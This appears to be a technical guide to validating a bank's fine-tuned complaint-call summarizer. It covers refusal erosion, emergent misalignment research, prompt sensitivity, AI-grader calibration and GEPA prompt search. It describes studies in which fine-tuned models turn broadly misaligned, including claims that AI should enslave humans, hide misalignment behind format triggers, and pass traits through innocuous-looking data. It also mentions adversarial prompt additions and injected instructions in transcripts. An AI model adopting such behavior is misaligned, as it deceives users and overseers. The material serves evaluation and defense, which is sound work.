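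The learning rate is one such setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, trained three models on seven ordinary tasks at rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate weakened refusals much more on most tasks. It usually improved task accuracy too, so developers who tune for accuracy alone will tend to choose it. The summarizer's rate is 0.0005, higher than both, though the comparison is rough because the effect of a learning rate also depends on α and batch size.

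A model that fulfils more harmful requests after fine-tuning may still recognize them as harmful. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 tuned versions. At the last token before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and 87% in the rest. A validator should therefore send the model actual harmful requests and check whether it fulfils them.

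Much of the damage also came early, so stopping training early would have prevented only part of it. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the share of requests fulfilled rose by 22 percentage points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

Developers often mix refusal examples into the training data, but this works unreliably. *DataRx* found that random examples from public safety datasets helped in some combinations of model and task, did little in others, and sometimes made the model less safe. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, harmful requests succeeded 59.2% of the time with random examples and 13.7% with selected ones, averaged over seven tasks on Llama-3-8B. The selection favored requests where the model's own response was furthest from a refusal. A developer should therefore find out which harmful requests the model fulfils before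 adding safety data.

Fine-tuning can also make the model refuse too often. The summarizer must not refuse to summarize a call because the customer mentions suicide, which may be the most important fact in the call. The test set needs calls like this as well as harmful requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which each response contained a security flaw and no warning. As intended, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions unrelated to code, claiming for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no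 misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

The 20% rate depends on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study picked those eight questions for interesting behavior, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The controls are the strongest part of the design. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a refusal test would have missed the problem.

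In the case closest to a bank's, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*). Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100, and the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers compared the tuned model with the original, not with one trained on sound financial advice. Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls, using the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of their 13 datasets, and those controls showed almost no misalignment.

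Whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned depends on the model and the training content. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

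### Competing explanations

One explanation is that training on bad answers changes the kind of speaker the model imitates. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through the model after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations lay largely along the same few directions in four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

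This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one model. The removal also eliminated the behavior the training was meant to teach, so it may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character. When Nadaf removed the same directions only after training, about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

Nadaf set out to test the rival explanation, accumulation, in which the weight changes that serve the narrow task also happen to affect other behavior, without any inference about the speaker. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the safety training a model received earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-aligned models deteriorated more supports this explanation. But Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model that had never received safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

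*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes emergent misalignment to similarity between the training data and other prompts, as the original model represents them. Some results in Zhang and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fit this account. A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but questions its robustness, having found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate improvement that a few good examples seemed to produce. A developer who reports a quick repair should therefore show that it holds when response length changes.

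The persona account has the best experimental support so far, but validators cannot yet use any of these explanations to predict from a dataset whether a particular model will become misaligned.

### What training logs and settings can predict

Zhang and colleagues found that, for a given model and dataset, lower training loss generally went with more misaligned behavior on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that fitted the data as well but behaved substantially better.

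Early stopping may help, but researchers disagree about how much. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found that models learned the task before becoming misaligned, but task performance kept improving after misalignment began, and they doubt that stopping early is enough. With bad medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein found no checkpoint that kept 90% of the task without significant misalignment. Their standard is also lenient, because a checkpoint passed if its score did not differ significantly from the control's, and a test with a small sample can miss a small difference.

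Lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance, though this result comes from a single setting on one model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried a penalty during training that suppressed misalignment for one epoch, but the misalignment returned when training continued. These findings support training the summarizer for two epochs rather than four, and give developers another reason to test a lower learning rate.

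However, the log can't be relied on to warn of misalignment. Nadaf could predict from the first training step how far the model would move toward misaligned answers on different test questions, with a correlation of almost 0.8. But much the same movement occurred when the training code came with a harmless explanation. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one random seed but not the other.

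### Bad data in experiments and in companies

Most of these experiments used answers that were bad throughout and at least partly written by another model, whereas a company's data usually has only scattered mistakes. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. From a sample of 200 example summaries, the validator estimated that no more than 1.5% of the summaries had invented outcomes.

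The difference is less reassuring given what Zhang and colleagues found when they trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most up-voted ones also caused some.

Mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set can hide misalignment from a standard test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in code. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind, and training on 10,000 harmless examples afterward did not remove it.

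For the bank, the nearest equivalent to deliberately bad data is a consistent slant, since specialists might omit complaints about staff or describe disputes in the bank's favor. None of these studies tested slanted summaries, so the size of the risk is unknown. Reading the examples is the best check when people wrote them, but it is weaker when a model did. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through number sequences that look harmless, even after filtering. The bank should therefore record which model wrote any generated examples.

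### A before-and-after test

Domingues and colleagues built their benchmark around a comparison that a bank can copy on a smaller scale.

1. **Train a control.** Use the same transcripts, settings and seed, but with summaries from a different, trusted model, and check a sample of them against the calls. Summaries from the same foundation model would make a weak control, because it already gives them a high probability and would learn little from them.
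2. **Write the probes before seeing any results.** Include instructions the model should follow, harmful requests, sensitive but legitimate calls, and ordinary questions that invite honesty or deception. Leave out anything the training was meant to change.
3. **Ask the questions in two forms.** Put each one to the model directly, then again inside the summarizer's own prompt and format. The second form looks for the hidden fault that Dubiński and colleagues found.
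4. **Run all the probes on the foundation model, the control and the summarizer.** Use the exact weights the bank will deploy.
5. **Score ability, coherence and refusal separately from misalignment.** People should check a sample of any scores that come from an AI judge.

The separate scores prevent several misreadings. Domingues and colleagues leave incoherent answers out of the misalignment rate, so the rate for a model that often produces nonsense is based on fewer answers. Refusing a harmful request is the right response, but it doesn't measure honesty. They also flag any result where ability falls by more than five points while misalignment rises, because some wrong answers may be mistakes rather than deception.

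One overall misalignment rate can also hide a great deal. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight standard questions in that study, although their discrimination score had worsened by 0.18. The score measures the change in a behavior's rate *r* as a share of the room it had to rise:

Shift = (*r* after − *r* before) / (1 − *r* before)

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 77%, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or 0.43. A validator should ask for the raw rates too, because a high starting rate makes the shift look large.

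AI judges are more dependable on some of these measures than others. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer fulfilled a harmful request. Schreiber and Goldstein's judges agreed only moderately on alignment, with a kappa of 0.65. Human reviewers should therefore spend most of their checking time on the alignment ratings.

Suppose the bank writes 300 probes of each kind. These results are illustrative:

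| Measure | Foundation model | Control | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual instructions followed | 264 | 258 | 240 |
| Coherent answers | 300 | 299 | 297 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 6 | 33 | 36 |
| Sensitive calls wrongly refused | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Misaligned answers, asked directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned answers, in the summarizer's format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusals weakened about equally in the control and the summarizer, so the specialists' summaries did not cause the change, and rewriting them would not help. The developers could try a lower learning rate or add selected refusal examples, then repeat every test on the new weights. If the bank accepts the weaker refusals because the model receives only transcripts, the approval should forbid other uses.

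The loss in following instructions is mostly specific to the summarizer. It failed 30 instructions that the control followed and followed 12 that the control failed. McNemar's test gives 18²/42 = 7.7, so *p* ≈ 0.006. The validator should read those 30 failures. If most are ordinary summaries written when the prompt asked for something else, the fine-tuning examples need more variety.

### No failures in 300 probes

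The zeros in the last two rows do not mean that the true rate is zero. The earlier formula for rare errors gives the upper limit after 300 clean results:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

The summarizer could therefore give misaligned answers to 1% of questions and still have a 5% chance of passing. The same limit applies to the foundation model, so comparing the two can't rule out a small increase in misaligned answers either.

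The 300 probes must be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each also produces 300 answers, but if the model tends to answer each question the same way every time, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Repeating questions helps find faults that appear only occasionally, but it does not replace asking new ones.

The limit also rises when the judge misses misaligned answers. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

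The 1% limit also applies only to questions like the probes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. More road-trip questions would have lowered the limit without finding the fault. For the summarizer, the validator should add calls where an honest summary would embarrass the bank, such as one in which an employee admits charging a fee by mistake.

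## Reviewing a written prompt

The summarizer's training examples and its held-out test used the same written prompt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of prompts. A prompt, unlike a set of weights, is plain text, so besides checking the justification, a reviewer can read the prompt line by line for faults, then measure how much the results depend on its exact wording.

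### Reading the prompt part by part

A business prompt usually has up to six parts: a role, a task, constraints, examples, an output format and inserted documents. For the summarizer, the inserted documents are the transcript and perhaps the bank's refund policy. Any part can contain conflicting instructions, ambiguous wording or unchecked assumptions, or omit a case it should cover. The faults below are illustrative.

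| Part | Conflict | Ambiguity | Missing case | Unsupported assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | A "complaints adviser" gives advice, but the task is to summarize | Whether the adviser speaks for the bank or the customer | Calls that are not complaints | The model knows the bank's rules |
| Task | One line says "the complaint", another "every complaint" | Whether grumbling about the wait counts | Two complaints, or none | The caller is the account holder |
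| Constraints | "Under 100 words" and "leave nothing out" | What counts as personal data | Which rule gives way when both can't hold | Staff will open the transcript |
| Examples | The sample summaries run to 150 words | Which features the model should copy | No example of a refused refund | Every call ends with a decision |
| Output format | One box for the complaint, though some calls have two | Whether "outcome" means promised or done | No way to enter "not stated" | Every complaint involves an amount |
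| Inserted documents | The policy contradicts what the employee told the customer | Where the transcript starts and ends | The document is missing or cut off | The policy is current |

Conflicts between a prompt's instructions and its examples are easy to miss, because developers often write the instructions first and add examples later. If the instructions allow 100 words and the examples use 150, the model may follow the limit on some calls and the examples on others. The reviewer should check every instruction against every example.

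To find ambiguity, the bank can ask two complaints specialists to follow the prompt literally on the same ten calls. Differences between their summaries point to the unclear lines. Developers can write a short test transcript for each case the prompt doesn't cover, such as a call that drops before the employee answers. They should also test a transcript in which the caller reads out something that sounds like an instruction to the software, which the model should summarize and not obey.

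Unsupported assumptions can do measurable harm. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect invented references in bibliographies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could search databases and was told to cross-check, it tended to call a reference fake as soon as one search found no match. It caught 97% of the fakes, up from 84% without the searches, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references, up from 41%. A missing database record is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist. Similarly, a transcript that never mentions a refund is weak evidence that the bank refused one, so the summarizer's prompt should tell the model to write "not stated" in that case.

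Prompts also collect lines that developers added after one bad result and never looked at again. The reviewer can ask which failure each line was meant to fix. Developers can then delete the line, rerun the development set, and leave the line out if the results are no worse.

### Fixed prompts, prompt libraries and free text

The developer's prompt is the same on every call, so the bank can test exactly what it will deploy. Free text typed by users is harder to test, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues count it as a model risk because people can word the same request in many ways and get output of varying quality. Suppose the bank lets complaint staff ask the summarizer follow-up questions. If one employee types "did she get her money back" and another types "refund status?", the model may count a promised refund as a yes for only one of them.

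Sharma proposes a library of approved prompts, which would replace open-ended questions with a list the bank can test. With 20 approved questions and 100 calls for each, people would have to mark 2,000 answers. A question that passed on 90 of its 100 calls would have a Wilson interval of 82.6% to 94.5% for its pass rate, which is wide but much better than no evidence.

A library also has drawbacks. Staff whose question isn't on the list may choose the nearest one and misread the answer, or paste the transcript into a tool the bank has never tested. Someone also has to retest the library when the model changes. If staff can edit an approved prompt before sending it, the approval doesn't cover the edited version.

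The choice between approved questions and free entry should depend on the depth of review. Approved questions, perhaps with blanks for a date or product name, suit uses where an error could cost a customer money. Free entry is reasonable for drafting and other light uses. Where a bank allows free entry, validators should draw test questions from the logs, typos included, because questions that developers invent tend to be tidier. They should also sample across employees, since 50 questions from one person are likely to be similar.

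### Early studies of sensitivity to wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

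Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points, changing the format made the other model win by at least as much 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 examples. An error bar calculated for one prompt does not account for this, since it covers only the choice of examples.

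In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrased instructions with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. They found that paraphrasing changed both the scores and the ranking of models, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026).

Why should two prompts with the same meaning give different results? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an answer based on the model's internal representations. For a small change, the difference in the log probability of the next token is at most about:

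(sensitivity of the output to the representation) × (distance between the two prompts' representations)

They found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from layer to layer, so the limit stayed high. Forcing the distance to zero at one layer reduced sensitivity. This is better evidence for their explanation than the formula alone, because a high limit allows a large difference but doesn't require one. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not hold for much larger ones.

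### Rigid scoring against real sensitivity

Some of the early variation came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other options. This method doesn't assess a full answer, so a model that would have explained the right answer in a sentence can be scored as wrong.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the same kinds of task in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When another language model compared each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The four open models' rankings also became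 more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The result depends on the quality of the scoring rule and does not require an AI grader. On the MATH benchmark, where the rule-based scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were about as stable under it (0.96) as under the AI grader. Some instability remained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the four open models' rank correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

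*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models were still sensitive to changes in the prompt. The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the worst change of each kind. Added text includes a persona or an emotional appeal, and padding means extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt.

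| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust, reducing the average drop under three kinds of word-level noise from 2.8 points to 2.4.

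The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around a question. In *Brittlebench*, the most consistent drops, and the largest for Claude and GPT-5, came from damaging the text of the question itself. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, far worse than most people's typing. When prompts were paraphrased, the closest match to Hua and colleagues' templates, seven of the eight models in *Brittlebench* lost 1.2 points or less.

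The real disagreement is over GPT-5's 5.7-point drop from paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues took each answer from a fixed tag in the output, so a correct answer outside the tag would have counted as wrong. Some of the drop could therefore come from the scoring fault that Hua and colleagues described. GPT-5 also scored only 74% on the clean questions, below Qwen3-32B's 82%, which suggests that minimal reasoning or the answer format lowered its score. Re-scoring the same answers by their meaning would show how much of the drop came from the scoring method. Until someone does this, developers have no good reason to assume that a strong model will be unaffected by a change in wording.

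The summarizer needs separate tests for rewording of the prompt and for errors in the input. The bank controls its prompt, but speech-recognition software will get some words wrong in almost every transcript. Developers can add typical errors, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", to clean transcripts and check whether the summaries still pass.

Developers should also test the role line and show that it helps. In *Brittlebench*, adding a persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 14.8 points, GPT-5's by 4.0 and Claude's by 1.0. A persona is of little use on exam questions, so a relevant role may do better on complaint calls.

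Evidence on what reduces prompt sensitivity is mixed. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and when the prompt included worked examples. However, they measured changes inside the model rather than changes in accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by as much as 16 points without worked examples and 27 points with them. The summarizer therefore still needs to be tested for sensitivity, even though its prompt includes three examples.

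### Stable rankings, unstable verdicts

Kim and colleagues also gave four models four versions of the prompt for checking 150 references. The models' ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts. But 17.4% of individual verdicts differed from those under the default prompt. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 21% of genuine references instead of 58%. Changes in the prompt's meaning, not just its wording, probably caused some of the differences, since one version removed the list of error types and another encouraged the model to admit uncertainty.

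Hua and colleagues found that flips also occur with closer equivalents. When people marked answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions. Averages hide this when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Sadrieh found that a template is rarely the best or worst on every example, and attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the specific combination of phrasing and example.

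A stable ranking may be enough for a bank comparing foundation models. The validator of the summarizer also needs to know which individual summaries got better or worse, because a customer whose complaint is left out doesn't benefit from another customer's better summary.

### Calibrating an AI grader

A test of five prompts on 500 transcripts produces 2,500 summaries. People have already marked 500 of them, but marking the other 2,000 by hand would take 333 hours and cost $20,000. Developers will want to use an AI grader instead, but its errors can make the summaries seem less sensitive to the choice of prompt than they are, or more sensitive.

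To calibrate the grader, the two reviewers whose kappa was 0.5 would first need to settle their disagreements. If their marks are wrong, the grader's measured accuracy is only its agreement with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. The reviewers would then mark a sample of summaries without seeing the grader's verdict or which prompt produced each summary.

Suppose people pass 200 summaries and fail 100. The grader passes 190 of the 200, a sensitivity of 95%, and fails 70 of the 100, a specificity of 70%. It will pass most good summaries and some bad ones:

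grader's pass rate = true rate × 0.95 + (1 − true rate) × 0.30

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. If the grader passes 88.5% of summaries:

true rate = (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65 = 90%

The grader also distorts comparisons between prompts. If its two error rates are the same for every prompt, it shrinks a true gap by a factor of 0.65, the denominator above. A gap of 7 points then appears as about 4.6, and the prompt looks less sensitive than it is. If the error rates differ between prompts, the grader can create a false gap. Suppose a rigid rule passes 95% of good summaries written as paragraphs but only 70% of those written as bullet points. If one prompt produces paragraphs and another produces bullet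 points, and both truly pass 90% of the time, they would score 88.5% and 66%.

For this reason, developers shouldn't calibrate the grader on one prompt's summaries and apply the correction to all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the same shortcut across models. For one grader on biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using a shared correction made the worse model appear better, with high confidence. Fiedler advises reporting the denominator for each system and being cautious when it is low or differs between systems. For the summarizer, people should mark a sample of summaries from each of the five prompts.

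The correction also adds uncertainty, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, the standard error with 500 graded summaries is:

√(0.885 × 0.115/500 + 0.1² × 0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05/200) / 0.65 ≈ 3.1 points

Having the grader mark 5,000 summaries would reduce this only to 2.4 points, because most of the remaining error comes from the 300 human marks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a simpler correction, which subtracts the average difference between the grader's marks and people's on a random sample. With 300 human marks, its standard error here is 2.1 points, which is higher than the 1.7 points from using the 300 human marks alone. Fiedler tested a refinement that gives the grader less weight when it is less accurate. It would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

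This grader therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate of the pass rate, though it may still help pick out summaries that people should read first. A more accurate grader would be worth using, but the developers have to demonstrate its accuracy on their own summaries. They should also keep the grader's model version and prompt constant. The grader works from a written prompt too, and Kim and colleagues showed how much a model's verdicts can shift when a few instructions change.

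### Testing five equivalent prompts

1. Write four alternatives to the approved prompt before seeing any results. Vary the wording, the order of the instructions and the layout, but not the requirements.
2. Ask two complaints specialists to confirm that all five ask for the same thing.
3. Run every prompt on the same transcripts, with the same model and decoding settings.
4. Have people mark the summaries without knowing which prompt produced them.
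5. Report each score, the mean, the range and the standard deviation, and count the transcripts whose verdict changes.

A full review might use all 500 held-out transcripts. For a standard review, using 150 would reduce the cost of the extra marking to $6,000 and still reveal a large drop. Developers must not then switch to whichever prompt scores best, because that would turn the held-out set into a development set. For the same reason, an algorithm that searches for better prompts needs examples from outside the held-out set.

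Suppose people mark all 2,500 summaries, and the five prompts score 91%, 90%, 88%, 90% and 84%. The second is the approved prompt, with the same 450 passes as before. The mean is 88.6%, the range is 7 points and the standard deviation is 2.8 points. The standard-error formula used earlier gives a sampling error of about 1.4 points for one prompt at the mean score.

The scores vary twice as much as that, so luck in the choice of transcripts is already an unlikely explanation. The case is stronger still because the prompts share their transcripts, so a confusing call tends to lower all five scores together. To see how much luck remains, the validator counts how many of the five summaries passed for each transcript:

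| Summaries that passed | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 390 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 |

From these counts, two prompts disagree on 45 transcripts on average. If the prompts were equally good, the gap between two scores would have a standard error of √45/500, or 1.3 points, and the five scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two prompts, compares the observed variance with this expected one:

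Q = (5 − 1) × 2.79² / 0.95² ≈ 35, so *p* < 0.00001

The wording therefore matters, but most of the effect comes from one prompt. The other four have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, not much more than chance would produce. The validator should compare the fifth prompt with the rest. If it has "the customer's problem" where the others have "each complaint", the specialists missed a difference in meaning, and the ambiguity should be removed. If nobody can find a difference, the model is sensitive to something that people consider irrelevant. Fine-tuning may have contributed, since the summarizer was trained only on the approved wording. Running the five prompts on the untuned foundation model would help show whether it did.

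Five prompts are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If scores across all reasonable wordings follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.8 from five of them is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.7 to 8.0. The mean is also less precise than it would be with 2,500 separate calls, because the bank's 2,500 marks come from only 500 calls. Its standard error is about 1.1 points rather than 0.6.

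The approved prompt still meets the bank's requirement that the lower end of the 95% interval be at least 85%. The prompts that scored 88% and 84% would both fail, with lower ends of 84.9% and 80.5%. The approval can stand because the bank will deploy the wording that passed. But it covers only that wording on that model, so even an edit that looks harmless, or a move to another model, calls for a new test.

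Of the 500 transcripts, 90 (18%) changed verdict at least once. The two prompts that scored 90% could disagree on 44 transcripts, with each passing 22 that the other failed. Some verdicts might also change if the bank ran the same prompt twice, so the validator needs repeated runs of the approved prompt for comparison before attributing all 90 changes to the wording.

The validator should then read the transcripts where the approved prompt failed and most of the alternatives passed. The model can summarize these calls correctly, and a clearer instruction might be enough to make it do so. The validator should also count serious errors separately here. If the model reports a refund correctly with the approved prompt but invents one with two equivalent prompts, the pass on that call depends on the prompt's exact wording, and the developers should add similar calls to the development set.

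## Reviewing prompts and hyper-parameters found by search

People wrote all five prompts in the last test. Developers can also have software write and score dozens of prompts, or train a model under dozens of settings, and keep the version that scores best. This saves work and often finds something a person would have missed. But if a validator asks why the prompt contains a certain line, the developers can say only that this version scored highest, so the validator has to judge the search as well as its result.

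### How GEPA finds a prompt

Most automatic prompt optimizers work in a similar loop. In *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025), a software library for prompt search, an optimizer scores some starting prompts on a development set, often has a second language model write new versions, and scores those. The optimizer returns ordinary text that developers can paste in place of the old prompt.

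GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is an optimizer that several later papers use as a benchmark. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out the procedure. Applied to the summarizer, it would run as follows:

1. The developers supply a simple starting prompt, a scoring rule and a limit on how many summaries the search may score. They divide the development transcripts into a feedback set and a selection set.
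2. The software scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set.
3. It picks a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs it on three feedback transcripts.
4. A second language model reads the prompt, the summaries, their scores and any comments, such as "omits the second complaint", and writes a revised prompt.
5. The software runs the revised prompt on the same three transcripts. If the score improves, the software scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
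6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the search reaches its limit. GEPA then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

A search that always revises the highest-scoring prompt tends to get stuck. At step 3, GEPA instead finds the best-scoring prompts for each selection transcript, removes any prompt that another one dominates, and randomly picks one of the rest to revise, favoring prompts that score best on many transcripts. On four tasks, this raised the average score of Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the highest-scoring prompt.

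An optimized prompt is text, so a validator can review it like any written prompt. The validator should also check it for details copied from the examples, because GEPA prompts the second model to include "niche and domain specific factual information" in the revised prompt. On complaint calls, this could include a customer's name or a fee that has since changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) looked for eight-word sequences copied from benchmark examples and found none in 16 of 19 optimized prompts. That method can miss names and fees, which are shorter than eight words, so the validator should search for those separately.

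Validators can also search for prompts that lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions to the instructions that would do this. Adding trivia about honey and the Nile cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer. A similar search on the summarizer could find weaknesses that five hand-written rewordings would miss.

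### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B. These are the test scores:

| Task | Test items | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
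| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | About 123 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30, five times each | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, using between 1,839 and 7,051 scored attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA's leads on HotpotQA and HoVer are too large to attribute to chance. Its lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question, and GRPO's lead on AIME amounts to about two of the 30 questions.

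The comparison with GRPO also depends on how well the researchers tuned GRPO. They gave GEPA and a rival prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, nearly the same number of attempts on each task. For GRPO, they tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, so it is hard to tell whether it had an equally good chance. GEPA's own settings also affect its results. With an option that merges successful prompts, its IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the untuned model's.

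This is a good reason to try a prompt search for the summarizer, but not to abandon fine-tuning. The bank fine-tunes on summaries written by specialists, not by reinforcement learning on scores. Bo and colleagues' comparison is closer to the bank's case, and fine-tuning beat prompt optimization in five of its eight rows.

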